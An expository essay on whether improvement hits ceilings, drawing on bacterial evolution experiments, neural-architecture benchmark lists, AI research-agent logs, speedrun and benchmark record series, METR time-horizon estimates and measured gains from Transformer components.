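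Before the longest data were available, most biologists expected a ceiling. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, called a plateau the most consistent result in over two decades of experimental evolution. Improvement also slowed greatly in Lenski's populations after the first few thousand generations.

In 2013, Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski compared two simple curves for this slowdown, a hyperbola, which levels off at a maximum fitness, and a power law, in which the logarithm of fitness rises in proportion to the logarithm of time, with no maximum. According to *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, both curves fitted the data well over 50,000 generations, but the power law fitted much better.

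*What is adaptation by natural selection?* also reports a test of the curves on data left out of the fit. A hyperbola that reaches half its final gain by generation 5,000 reaches 80% of it by generation 20,000 and 91% by generation 50,000, so fitness grows little in the last 30,000 generations. Under a power law, fitness grows by about the same factor from generation 20,000 to 50,000 as it did from 8,000 to 20,000. The power law, fitted only to early data, accurately predicted fitness far into the future. This is stronger evidence than a better fit, since flexible curves often fit past data and then predict badly.

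Wiser and colleagues explained the power law with two processes. Lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, so many of those mutations are lost, and a given mutation brings a smaller advantage to a fitter strain. Gains that shrink in this way can still add up without limit. For example, if the k-th gain is 10% divided by k (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the level reaches roughly twice its starting value after a thousand steps and four times after a million.

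The result doesn't rule out every ceiling, because a hyperbola approaches its ceiling particularly quickly. The gap shrinks like 1/t, the rate for α = 1 with a steady supply of draws. With α = 5, the gap would shrink like t^(−1/5), and only about 17% of the gap left at generation 20,000 would close by generation 50,000, making the curve much harder to tell from a power law. The power law also has to fail eventually, since no bacterium can copy itself instantly. Lenski's experiment is good evidence against a nearby ceiling but provides little evidence about a distant one.

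*Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* analysed a shorter experiment, in which 66 yeast strains evolved for about 500 generations and had their fitness measured at two points in time. The power law was the most probable model, but none of the alternatives could be rejected. Another 230 strains, evolved at two temperatures, gave the same result.

### Lists of every possible design

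In machine learning, a few research groups have removed the uncertainty about the ceiling by testing every design in a fixed list. According to *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), NAS-Bench-101 contains 423,624 small image-recognition networks, which are all the distinct ones its rules allow. Its makers trained each network three times at each of four training lengths, for a total of over five million runs. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) lists 15,625 designs. Each has four nodes joined by six connections, and each connection uses one of five operations, which gives 5⁶ combinations.

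These lists let researchers compare search methods without training any networks. They also show exactly how random search performs. The best of n different designs drawn at random from a list of N has an average rank of (N + 1)/(n + 1), where rank 1 is the best.

| Designs tried | Average rank of the best found, out of 423,624 | Average rank of the best found, out of 15,625 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,194 | 155 |
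| 1,000 | 423 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 42 | 1.6 |

The best of a hundred random tries lands in about the top 1% of either list, and the best of a thousand in about the top 0.1%. But a thousand tries have only a 0.24% chance of including the best network in the larger list.

How far random search falls short of the best accuracy depends on how many designs are near the top. With a complete list of designs, these can be counted directly, without a fit. The same count gives α, and the accuracy gap shrinks like n^(−1/α) as long as many designs are still better than the best one found. After that, the search finds the last few better designs one at a time, and the gap is exactly zero once it has tried them all.

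Chance also affects which design appears to be the best. If all 423,624 networks were equally good and had the 0.12-point retraining noise that Lourie and colleagues measured, the luckiest single run would beat the average by more than half a point. Averaging three runs would reduce this to about a third of a point. Real networks differ in quality, so luck matters less, but it probably still accounts for some of the known best network's lead.

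Every list like this is finite, so it has a ceiling whatever the shape of its tail. Only 2,583 single-letter changes to the gene for Schenk's enzyme are possible, and one of them must give the largest gain. The heavy tail that Schenk and colleagues found describes how the gains are spread below that maximum.

A list's ceiling can also be well below that of the wider field. Suppose the 423,624 networks were random draws from a much larger set of possible designs with α = 5. The best network in the list would fall short of the larger set's ceiling by about 7% of the full range. Someone with the complete table could identify the best network in it but could not learn about the remaining 7%.

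### AI agents that log their own research

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly let AI agents run machine-learning experiments by themselves. An agent proposes a change, edits the code, trains a model and logs the result, whether the change succeeds or fails. These logs are the nearest thing so far to a full record of research draws.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, ran agents on three tasks. In Parameter Golf, the agents had to lower the prediction error of a tiny language model that must train within ten minutes. In NanoChat-D12, they had to raise a language model's score on a set of tests within a fixed training budget. In CIFAR-10 Airbench96, they had to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy as fast as possible. Of 1,197 trials, 45 were kept as improvements, 592 gave valid results that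 were no better, and the rest crashed or broke a rule.

The table compares the number of improvements with the number that independent draws would produce on average if the starting recipe were an ordinary earlier draw.

| Task | Trials | Improvements | Expected from independent draws | Total gain | Average gain per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | 900 | 36 | 6.4 | 0.81% | 0.02% |
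| NanoChat-D12 | 200 | 5 | 4.9 | 38.7% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | 97 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.59% | 1.2% |

The match for the last two tasks is partly luck, since the starting recipes were better than ordinary draws and should have been harder to beat. Parameter Golf doesn't match, because its agents found more than five times as many improvements as independent draws would produce. They must have been learning from earlier trials or building on them.

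A set of shorter Parameter Golf runs supports this. In 200 trials each, three teams that could read the log of earlier trials found 10, 14 and 16 improvements, while a fourth that couldn't read it found three. The fourth team's result fits independent draws, which give fewer than five improvements on average. The independent-draw model may therefore describe an ordinary field less well than it describes researchers who can't see each other's results.

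The gains in Parameter Golf also shrank quickly. In the first 200 trials, 16 improvements lowered the error by 0.0079 units. In the next 700, 20 improvements lowered it by only about 0.0009, so the average improvement was about a tenth as large. Some of the late improvements may be noise. *AutoScientists* (2026), which logs every attempt in a similar task, reports that the same measure varies by about 0.0007 between training runs that differ only in their random seed. The average late improvement in Parameter Golf was less than a tenth of that variation, although Parameter Golf may have less noise.

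#### Why shrinking gains are ambiguous

*Rehearse* (2026) gives the sizes of gains more directly, from the logs of a system called AutoSOTA. In the first two iterations, 70% of the agents' changes improved the result, by an average of 3.6%. From the sixth iteration onwards, 43% improved it, by an average of 0.3%. If unsuccessful changes count as zero, the average gain per attempt fell roughly twentyfold, from about 2.5% to 0.13%.

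Independent draws would have had a success rate of at most about 14% by the sixth iteration, so here too the agents did better than chance. The size of the gains fell twelvefold, a much steeper fall than the normal distribution would produce over so few attempts. A ceiling on levels could explain this, but so could the agents trying their most promising ideas first. In that case gains would shrink even without a ceiling, because later attempts would come from a worse part of the same distribution.

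A log that records only when gains occurred is even less informative. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tried over 200 configurations and improved its target metric by 52%, mostly in the first 50 experiments. Gains can slow this way even without a ceiling. With independent exponential draws, which have no upper limit, about three quarters of the expected progress over 200 attempts comes in the first 50.

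One large gain can also dominate a run. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed a single agent through about a hundred experiments on an unusual image-recognition network. One early idea accounted for roughly 80% of the total gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and many smaller gains made up the rest. The run started from a weak baseline, where a large first gain is easy to find, so this pattern may not reflect a heavy-tailed distribution of gains.

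#### Plateaus that ended

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent also made little progress over several dozen hypotheses, then recovered after its human supervisors gave it more options, including access to published research. The underlying AI model stayed the same. Safdar and Saadeldin caution that they changed several things at once and that this was a single run. They also attribute part of the plateau to the rule that the agent had to discard any change that didn't immediately improve the result, which kept it from accepting a temporary loss to reach something better.

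Agents in *Organon* (2026) could revise their own search method. On one mathematical problem, the record stood for 41 attempts until the agent began showing its workers the code of the strongest other candidates. On another, the record stood for 35 attempts until the agent changed how it allotted computing time.

These stalls are weaker evidence than they look, both for a ceiling and for the benefit of new methods. If draws are independent, the best of the first 40 attempts remains the record through the next 41 about half the time, so a stall of that length is no sign of a ceiling. The end of a stall also doesn't prove that the new method was responsible. The agents revised their methods about 11 times in a typical run, so a new record would often follow a revision by chance. Stronger evidence that the revisions helped comes from seven runs in which the original method never improved on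 the starting program and all the progress came after the agent had changed the method.

Different runs of the same agent can also stop at different levels. In *Rehearse*, an unmodified agent tried to reduce the error of a forecasting model in five separate runs of 100 experiments. The reductions were 31%, 31%, 33%, 45% and 60%. Someone who saw only one of the three lowest results might have concluded that the limit was about a third.

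### From a fixed list to open research

The arithmetic of records and the effect of noise on late improvements carry over from these experiments to AI research in general, but the ceilings mostly don't. A list of designs has a ceiling because nobody may add to it, whereas a researcher who runs out of good designs can change the list. An agent's plateau measures the limits of the changes it can make and of the ways it searches among them.

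Some ceilings stay the same when the list changes because they come from the metric, like the 100% limit on accuracy. Training time can't fall below zero, and a language model's prediction error can't fall below the true unpredictability of the text. These limits apply to every future method, but an agent may be far from them when it stops improving.

The logs also cover a narrow kind of research. Only 13% of the trials that Ning and colleagues ran were labelled as changes to a network's architecture, although they call this a strict lower bound on the share of more structural changes. They say their agents combined known techniques and never proposed anything as new as the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A distribution of gains from such logs therefore describes the tuning and recombining of existing methods, and may miss the rare large draws that matter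 most for sudden jumps.

Geneticists compare every mutant with the same wild type, so all the gains come from one distribution. Research agents usually adopt each improvement and measure the next change against the new method, so their gains come from a distribution that shifts with every success. Fitting one generalized Pareto distribution to Parameter Golf's 36 improvements would mix large early gains with tiny late ones and could make the tail look heavier than it is at any stage. In a better experiment, agents would test a few thousand changes against one frozen recipe, with enough repeats to separate real gains from noise. The result would hold only for that recipe, so someone would have to repeat it on later recipes to learn whether the ceiling moves.

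## Series of records in games, benchmarks and AI capability

An agent's log includes failed attempts, but in most fields public lists of records give only the date and size of each improvement. Such a list still allows two checks on the model of independent draws: how fast improvements shrink from one record to the next, and whether the waits between records lengthen as the model predicts.

### How improvements shrink

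Few machine-learning benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, have more than a dozen records. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) therefore started with speedrunning, where players compete to finish a computer game in the shortest time. They used 1,731 world records from 25 categories, each a popular game played under a particular set of rules and each with at least 50 records. For machine learning, they used 1,552 improvements on the best published result across 435 benchmarks, up to November 2021, and included only scores that run from 0% to 100%.

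For speedruns, they defined the size of an improvement as the natural logarithm of the old record time divided by the new one. If a record falls from 100 seconds to 98, the size is about 0.02, or 2%. They then fitted the formula

size of the t-th improvement = A · t^β · (a random factor),

where A sets the size of the first improvement and β sets how quickly later ones shrink. With β = −1, the tenth improvement is typically a tenth as large as the first, and with β = −0.5 it is about a third as large.

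Record times have a positive floor if the improvements, measured in the logarithm of the time, add up to a finite total. With β = −2, the sizes are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their sum never exceeds 1.65, so the record time stays above some positive fraction of the first record. With β = −1, the sizes are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so the record time tends to zero. The floor is positive only when β is below −1, and Erdil and Sevilla's approximation then puts it at the first record times e^(A/(β + 1)). If A is 0.1 and β is −1.5, the floor is 82% of the first record.

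Over the first 50 records in each speedrunning category, the average β was −0.934, with a 95% interval from −1.011 to −0.858. The interval includes −1, so it is unclear from these data whether a typical category has a floor. The exponents vary between categories with a standard deviation of about 0.09, which would put roughly a quarter of categories below −1.

Whether the fit implies a floor also depends on the number of records. When Erdil and Sevilla fitted only the first ten in each category, β was −1.30, clearly below −1, which would put the floor of a typical category at roughly half its first record. With fifty records, the fit no longer implied a floor. Similarly, estimated limits on human lifespan moved higher as the threshold age increased.

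Every game takes some time to play, so record times in every category have a positive floor, whatever exponent the regression gives. An exponent above −1 means only that the records so far show no sign of that floor. On the fifty-record fit, about 40 improvements halve a typical record time, but cutting it to a tenth would take tens of thousands. Erdil and Sevilla worked out which distribution of independent draws would produce β = −1. The chance of a time below x would be exp(−(c/x)^(1/A)) for some constant c, which is the bounded Gumbel-domain law that Fraga Alves and Neves studied, with its lower limit at zero seconds.

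Benchmarks gave a different exponent, with an average β of −0.573 and an interval from −0.686 to −0.460. Because error rates lie between 0 and 1, Erdil and Sevilla converted them to log-odds and defined an improvement as the fall in the log-odds of an error. They expected most benchmarks to have a lowest achievable error rate above zero, and improvements to shrink faster close to it. They found no sign of this faster shrinking in the data, and concluded that these benchmarks were still far from their lowest achievable error rates.

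Independent normal draws would give an exponent near −0.5, since their k-th record lies near √(2k). So on the log-odds scale, benchmark records look like draws from a thin-tailed distribution with no ceiling. Distributions in the Weibull domain, which have a ceiling, would instead give steps that shrink exponentially with the record number.

Erdil and Sevilla compared those two shapes by predicting the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks. The average error was 10.6% with power-law shrinkage, 10.8% with exponential shrinkage and 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. They say they can't distinguish the two shapes with their data. The average benchmark contributed fewer than four improvements to the fit, too few to show a bounded tail. Researchers probably also abandon a benchmark once it stops yielding improvements, so published records seldom cover the part of the curve where a ceiling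 would show.

#### Unusually large improvements

The logarithm of the random factor in the benchmark fit has a standard deviation of about 1, so the middle 95% of improvements at a given point in a series span a factor of about 54. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that an improvement ten times the recent size comes about once in 50, while the fitted spread gives about once in 60. With independent exponential draws, a step ten times the median would come about once in a thousand, so real series contain far more large jumps than the simplest thin-tailed model gives. Some of these jumps may reflect publishing habits, since a group can save up several ideas and report them as one result.

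An improvement ten times the typical size may still be modest. In Erdil and Sevilla's example, a benchmark's first improvement is 1 unit of log-odds, which cuts the odds of an error by 63%. After about 55 improvements, the typical improvement is 0.135 units, and there is about a 2% chance of one as large as the first.

A few speedruns also showed a break in trend, where slow progress suddenly became fast. Erdil and Sevilla left these breaks out of their model because they had too few to study, and no series seemed to have more than one. The breaks show that a series can flatten before it reaches its ceiling. Players may have used up one approach to the game, and the series can later start improving again.

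### Waits between records

If attempts are independent and arrive at a constant rate, the time between records should grow roughly exponentially. Erdil and Sevilla prove that, under this model, the total number of attempts grows by an average factor of e, about 2.7, from one record to the next. In both of their datasets, the time between records was roughly constant or grew slowly, and they judged that visual inspection was enough to reject the model.

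The number of speedrun records is enough to rule out independent draws from a fixed distribution. By the 1/k rule, fifty records would take about 3 × 10²¹ independent attempts, far more than players could make. The evidence from benchmarks is weaker, because the average benchmark had a first result and 3.6 improvements, which would take only about 55 attempts. The argument for benchmarks therefore rests on the timing of the records. Four waits are too few to show much about any single benchmark, but 435 benchmarks together provide much more evidence.

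The model can still fit a steady pace of records if the number of attempts grows exponentially. At a growth rate of r per year, the expected number of records rises by about r a year. Jones's recipes have this effect if ingredients arrive at a steady rate, because each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes.

The number of attempts has to grow fast, however. It must multiply by 2.7 every year to produce one record a year, and by 20 every year to produce three. A speedrun with fifty records in ten years would need about 150-fold growth every year, which no community of players could sustain. Growth in attempts is a more plausible explanation for a benchmark with one record a year in a rapidly growing field.

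Speedrunners copy the best known route and try to improve it, so their attempts are more like step draws. If every attempt starts from the current best and has the same chance of beating it, waits between records stay constant even when effort doesn't grow. But step draws from a fixed distribution would also keep the average improvement the same size, and the actual improvements clearly shrink. The records therefore resemble step draws in their timing and level draws in the size of their improvements. Both patterns would fit a model in which people build on the best method while the gains still available from it get smaller.

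Erdil and Sevilla reject the rescue for another reason. Someone who may choose both the tail of the distribution and the rate of attempts can reproduce any series of records, using the rate to match the dates and the tail to match the sizes. If the draws are independent, the sizes still carry information about the tail, because the values of successive records don't depend on how quickly the attempts came. But the dates can then be used only to infer how effort must have grown, which leaves no data to test whether the draws were independent.

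An independent count of attempts would make the test possible again, as it did for the Parameter Golf agents, whose improvements were too frequent to come from independent draws. Erdil and Sevilla had no such count for either dataset. Their exponents describe how improvements shrink and help with forecasting. After fitting the first ten records in each speedrun, Erdil and Sevilla predicted 1,481 later improvements with an average error of 0.59%, against 0.77% for a forecast of no improvement. But the exponents are much weaker evidence about the distribution that research draws from.

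### Benchmarks that filled up

Erdil and Sevilla's benchmark data end in 2021. Since then, AI systems have come close to full marks on many tests, some much harder than any in the dataset. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reported that leading systems' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from about 75% to 85% within a year. On FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, their scores rose from about 10% to about 25% during 2025.

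The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated.

The first score is on the original 50 problems, and the second is on the 43 that remained after Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if the same share of Tier 4 had been unanswerable at launch, the early score would have been only about 9% of the answerable problems, so nearly all of the rise is real. Errors can also put a test's ceiling below 100%. If a tenth of a test's answers are wrong, a perfect system will score about 90%.

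Benchmark scores can level off near 100% while the underlying ability keeps improving, because the test has a maximum score. Suppose every question has the same difficulty, and a system's log-odds of answering one correctly rise by two units a year. Its scores in successive years would be 12%, 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8%. The yearly gain falls from 38 percentage points to less than two, even though ability improves at a constant rate. If ability were accelerating, the scores would flatten sooner.

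In *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, the blogger splained argues against Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School who had drawn exponential curves through the scores on four benchmarks. As splained points out, no score can exceed 100%, yet Mollick's curve for GDPval, a test of professional work, would have passed that limit in April 2026. An S-shaped logistic curve, which levels off at a maximum, suits such scores better. But splained also takes the levelling as evidence that AI itself was improving more slowly. That doesn't follow, because scores on any scale with a maximum must level off as they approach it. Scores on such tests are therefore poor evidence of either acceleration or a slowdown.

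A test also can't measure further improvement once a system gets a perfect score. A system that answers all 43 of Tier 4's problems could have a true success rate on similar problems anywhere above about 93%, at 95% confidence. It might fail one in fifteen or one in ten thousand, and its error rate could fall a hundredfold without changing the score.

Researchers respond by writing a harder test, on which the best systems again score low. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), introduced in November, covers eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12%. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored close to the maximum on Tier 4 two months earlier, scored 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Safety filters that block some requests lowered its score, and it ranked first when the three affected fields were left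 out. Neither a low score on a new test nor a high score on an old one shows how close AI capability is to a ceiling. Scores on the new test aren't comparable with those on the old, so no long trend line connects them (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*).

How close a model gets to the maximum score can depend on how the testers run the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with software designed around OpenAI's model, and 62.7% with the test's neutral software. The higher score suggests that progress on the test is over, although more than a third of the range remains with the neutral software.

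### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, designed a measure meant to avoid these ceilings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives a model many tasks of known length and fits

chance of success = σ(b · (ln h − ln t)),

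where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon has no maximum, and by this measure the best models had doubled their horizons about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, stood at about 110 minutes.

#### The sigmoid fit

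Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that a plateau fits the same data equally well. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that grows exponentially at first and then levels off, to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

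Ge and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't fair. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, while they fitted the horizon itself. A 30% error is 54 minutes on a three-hour horizon and about one minute on a four-minute horizon, so after squaring, the first counts about two thousand times as much. The sigmoid therefore fits the last few models closely, and the early ones have almost no effect on it. It also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues judged every fit on the same points they had used to make it.

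Their second, more theoretical model treats a system's horizon as base capability multiplied by a boost from reasoning. Base capability comes from larger models and more data. Reasoning is the step-by-step problem solving that developers have trained into models since late 2024. Each factor follows its own sigmoid. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids keeps growing until the last one bends, and then levels off. Young's model of successive bounded technologies works in much the same way. Ge and colleagues placed the bend in base capability in November 2024 and the bend in reasoning in June 2026. In their model, progress would then plateau without another breakthrough of the same kind.

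They presented both models as plausible and proposed judging them by later data. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly two hours, so the first model implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. The second model follows METR's seven-month trend until July 2026, when the horizon would be about seven hours, and can rise to at most about twice that.

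#### What later models did

The table gives the estimates that METR or reports on its work have put out since the summer of 2025.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

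A rise from three hours to forty in thirteen months is a doubling about every three and a half months, so on these figures growth sped up after June 2025. Opus 4.5 was already above the ceiling implied by the first model. METR had added it to its chart in December 2025, but it isn't among the fifteen models that Ge and colleagues used.

The later figures are much less certain than the early ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little to set an upper bound on its ability. He concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR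 reported in January 2026 that the set held 228 tasks, 31 of which took a human eight hours or more. None took longer than 30 hours.

When a model solves nearly all the tasks in this set, its horizon estimate becomes noisier and probably too high, whereas on a percentage test the score flattens near its maximum, which can look like a plateau. METR (2026) re-examined its estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6 in several ways.

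- Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.
- Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes.
- Errors in the human times probably inflate the estimates for the best models, and a rough correction took off about 30%, though anything from nothing to 60% was possible.

Any one of these central corrections leaves the estimate for Opus 4.6 above seven hours. The low end of METR's interval, five hours, is also above the four-hour ceiling that the first sigmoid implies. That sigmoid could be right only if several errors all inflated the estimate and happened to add up.

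The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a newer set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's chart in November 2026, adding tasks that take humans far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that models now complete tasks of about a working week and that this length still doubles every 3.6 months. The number is second-hand and rounded, but even a threefold error would leave the horizon at about the highest level the second model allows.

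Another METR study points the same way. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and examined test scores for all its models, including unreleased ones. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up its own development) reports that the scores had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A bend in mid-2025 would have produced the opposite. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check most of the argument. The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the old rate of progress before and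 after it.

#### Other kinds of work

Time horizons depend on the tasks used to measure them. METR found earlier that horizons for visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. The exponential trend may also be a poor guide to work that nobody can score automatically. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

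Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are much shorter, and grow more slowly, in data from real work inside AI companies than in METR's chart. The best such data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

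Applying METR's formula to these four numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are less than a tenth of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra, so Naam is right about the level. The horizon doubled every five months, more slowly than on METR's chart, but two dates can't show whether growth is levelling off. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so part of the change may come from a different mix of tasks.

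### Why the height of a sigmoid is hard to estimate

METR declined to fit a logistic curve to its horizons because it had seen no slowdown, and because tiny differences in the data would produce wildly different maximum heights. The algebra shows why. A sigmoid with ceiling H, growth rate r and inflection at time m has the value

h(t) = H / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

Long before the inflection, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and h(t) is close to H·e^(−rm)·e^(rt). Data from this period therefore determine r and the product H·e^(−rm), but not H itself. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection later by one doubling time leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged.

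Suppose today's horizon is two hours and has been doubling about every four months. The table compares two sigmoids that pass through today's value with the same r, one with a ceiling of 20 hours and the other with a ceiling of 2,000 hours.

| Time | Ceiling of 20 hours | Ceiling of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One year ago | 16 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Today | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| In one year | 9.4 hours | 15.9 hours |
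| In two years | 17.5 hours | 120 hours |

A year ago, the two histories differ by only about a tenth, while METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. But the forecasts differ sevenfold after two years. A fitting program will still return a single best ceiling, which depends mostly on whether the last few models happened to land slightly above or below the trend.

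A sigmoid falls below pure exponential growth by a fraction equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10% below the exponential at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% below, or one doubling behind, at half the ceiling. If measurements can be off by a factor of two, a single one can't reliably show the bend until the horizon is past half its ceiling, though a long run of good measurements could show it somewhat earlier.

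The tasks also have to be long enough. A curve with a 40-hour ceiling would have its inflection at 20 hours, above the 16 hours at which METR's estimates became unreliable in May 2026. If progress had begun to bend towards such a ceiling that spring, the chart could not have shown it.

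## Measured sizes of AI improvements and the known limits on them

Benchmark scores and time horizons mix the effects of many improvements with those of growing compute. To measure a single improvement, researchers train the same model with and without it. They usually report a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to get the same result without the change. If a new method takes 10 days to reach a result that takes the old one 20 days on the same chips, its gain is 2. A gain below 1 means the change makes training less efficient. Each gain is a step draw because it multiplies the efficiency of the current recipe.

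### Seven well-known algorithms

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated the gains from seven algorithms that most developers of large language models know. Josephson (2025), a member of this University of Chicago team, summarises the work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter.

Some gains can be calculated from published results. The best earlier model on one translation task took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. The basic Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, an about 23-fold reduction in compute. A larger Transformer matched a group of models that had taken about 52 times as much compute.

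They then tested five of the seven algorithms on two small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (adjustable weights). They trained each model for 50,000 steps on web text. The gain is 50,000 divided by the number of steps the modified model needed to reach the original model's final loss (prediction error). With layer normalization, the smaller model needed about 27,000 steps, a gain of 1.84. If a modified model never reached that loss, they took its best loss and counted how many steps the original had needed to reach it.

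| Algorithm | What it does | Gain from published results | Measured, 50 million parameters | Measured, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all the words in a passage at once | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only a few of many sub-networks for each word | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Compares each word with only some of the earlier ones | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
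| Rotary position embeddings | Encode word order as rotations | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model is in use | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | Fits the calculation to the chip's memory | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Sanderson and colleagues call rotary embeddings, layer normalization and FlashAttention compute-independent because they help at every scale. They call the other four compute-dependent because their main benefits appear only with a lot of compute. The two compute-dependent algorithms they tested hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. That fits the classification, but it is weak evidence for a fivefold gain at much larger scales, since the larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one.

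Small differences in the table mean little. FlashAttention performs the same calculation in a different order, so its true gain is 1, but its measured gain is 1.06. The team also lists the gain from sparse attention at 110 million parameters as 0.964, but by their own definition it should be at least 1, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the original model (3.418 against 3.542).

The measure also leaves out some practical gains. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, but this doesn't count as a compute-equivalent gain because the number of operations stayed the same.

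### Ablations of a modern recipe

An ablation removes one component from a working system to see how much it contributed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they revised in 2026, did this to a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They found these gains:

- 1.87 from normalizing the numbers before each layer and not after it
- 1.67 from AdamW, a method of adjusting the weights, over the older stochastic gradient descent
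- 1.44 from rotary embeddings over the original way of encoding word order
- 1.17 from a newer activation function, the simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input
- less than 1.05 from the choice among three common schedules for the learning rate

None of these changes doubled efficiency. The largest gain by far came from replacing the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, with the Transformer. At this small scale, even an early Transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM.

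#### Gains that overlap

AI improvements can combine to give less than the product of their separate gains, although forecasts often assume that a twofold gain and a threefold gain make a sixfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues recreated an early Transformer by reverting four components of a modern one at once. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted advantage of 3.55 times for the modern version, but the measured advantage was only 1.33 times. Against the LSTM, the predicted advantage was 21.7 times and the measured one was 7.9 times.

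They explain this with a car. A Model T engine may run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Testing each modern part by swapping in the old one therefore exaggerates the modern part's contribution.

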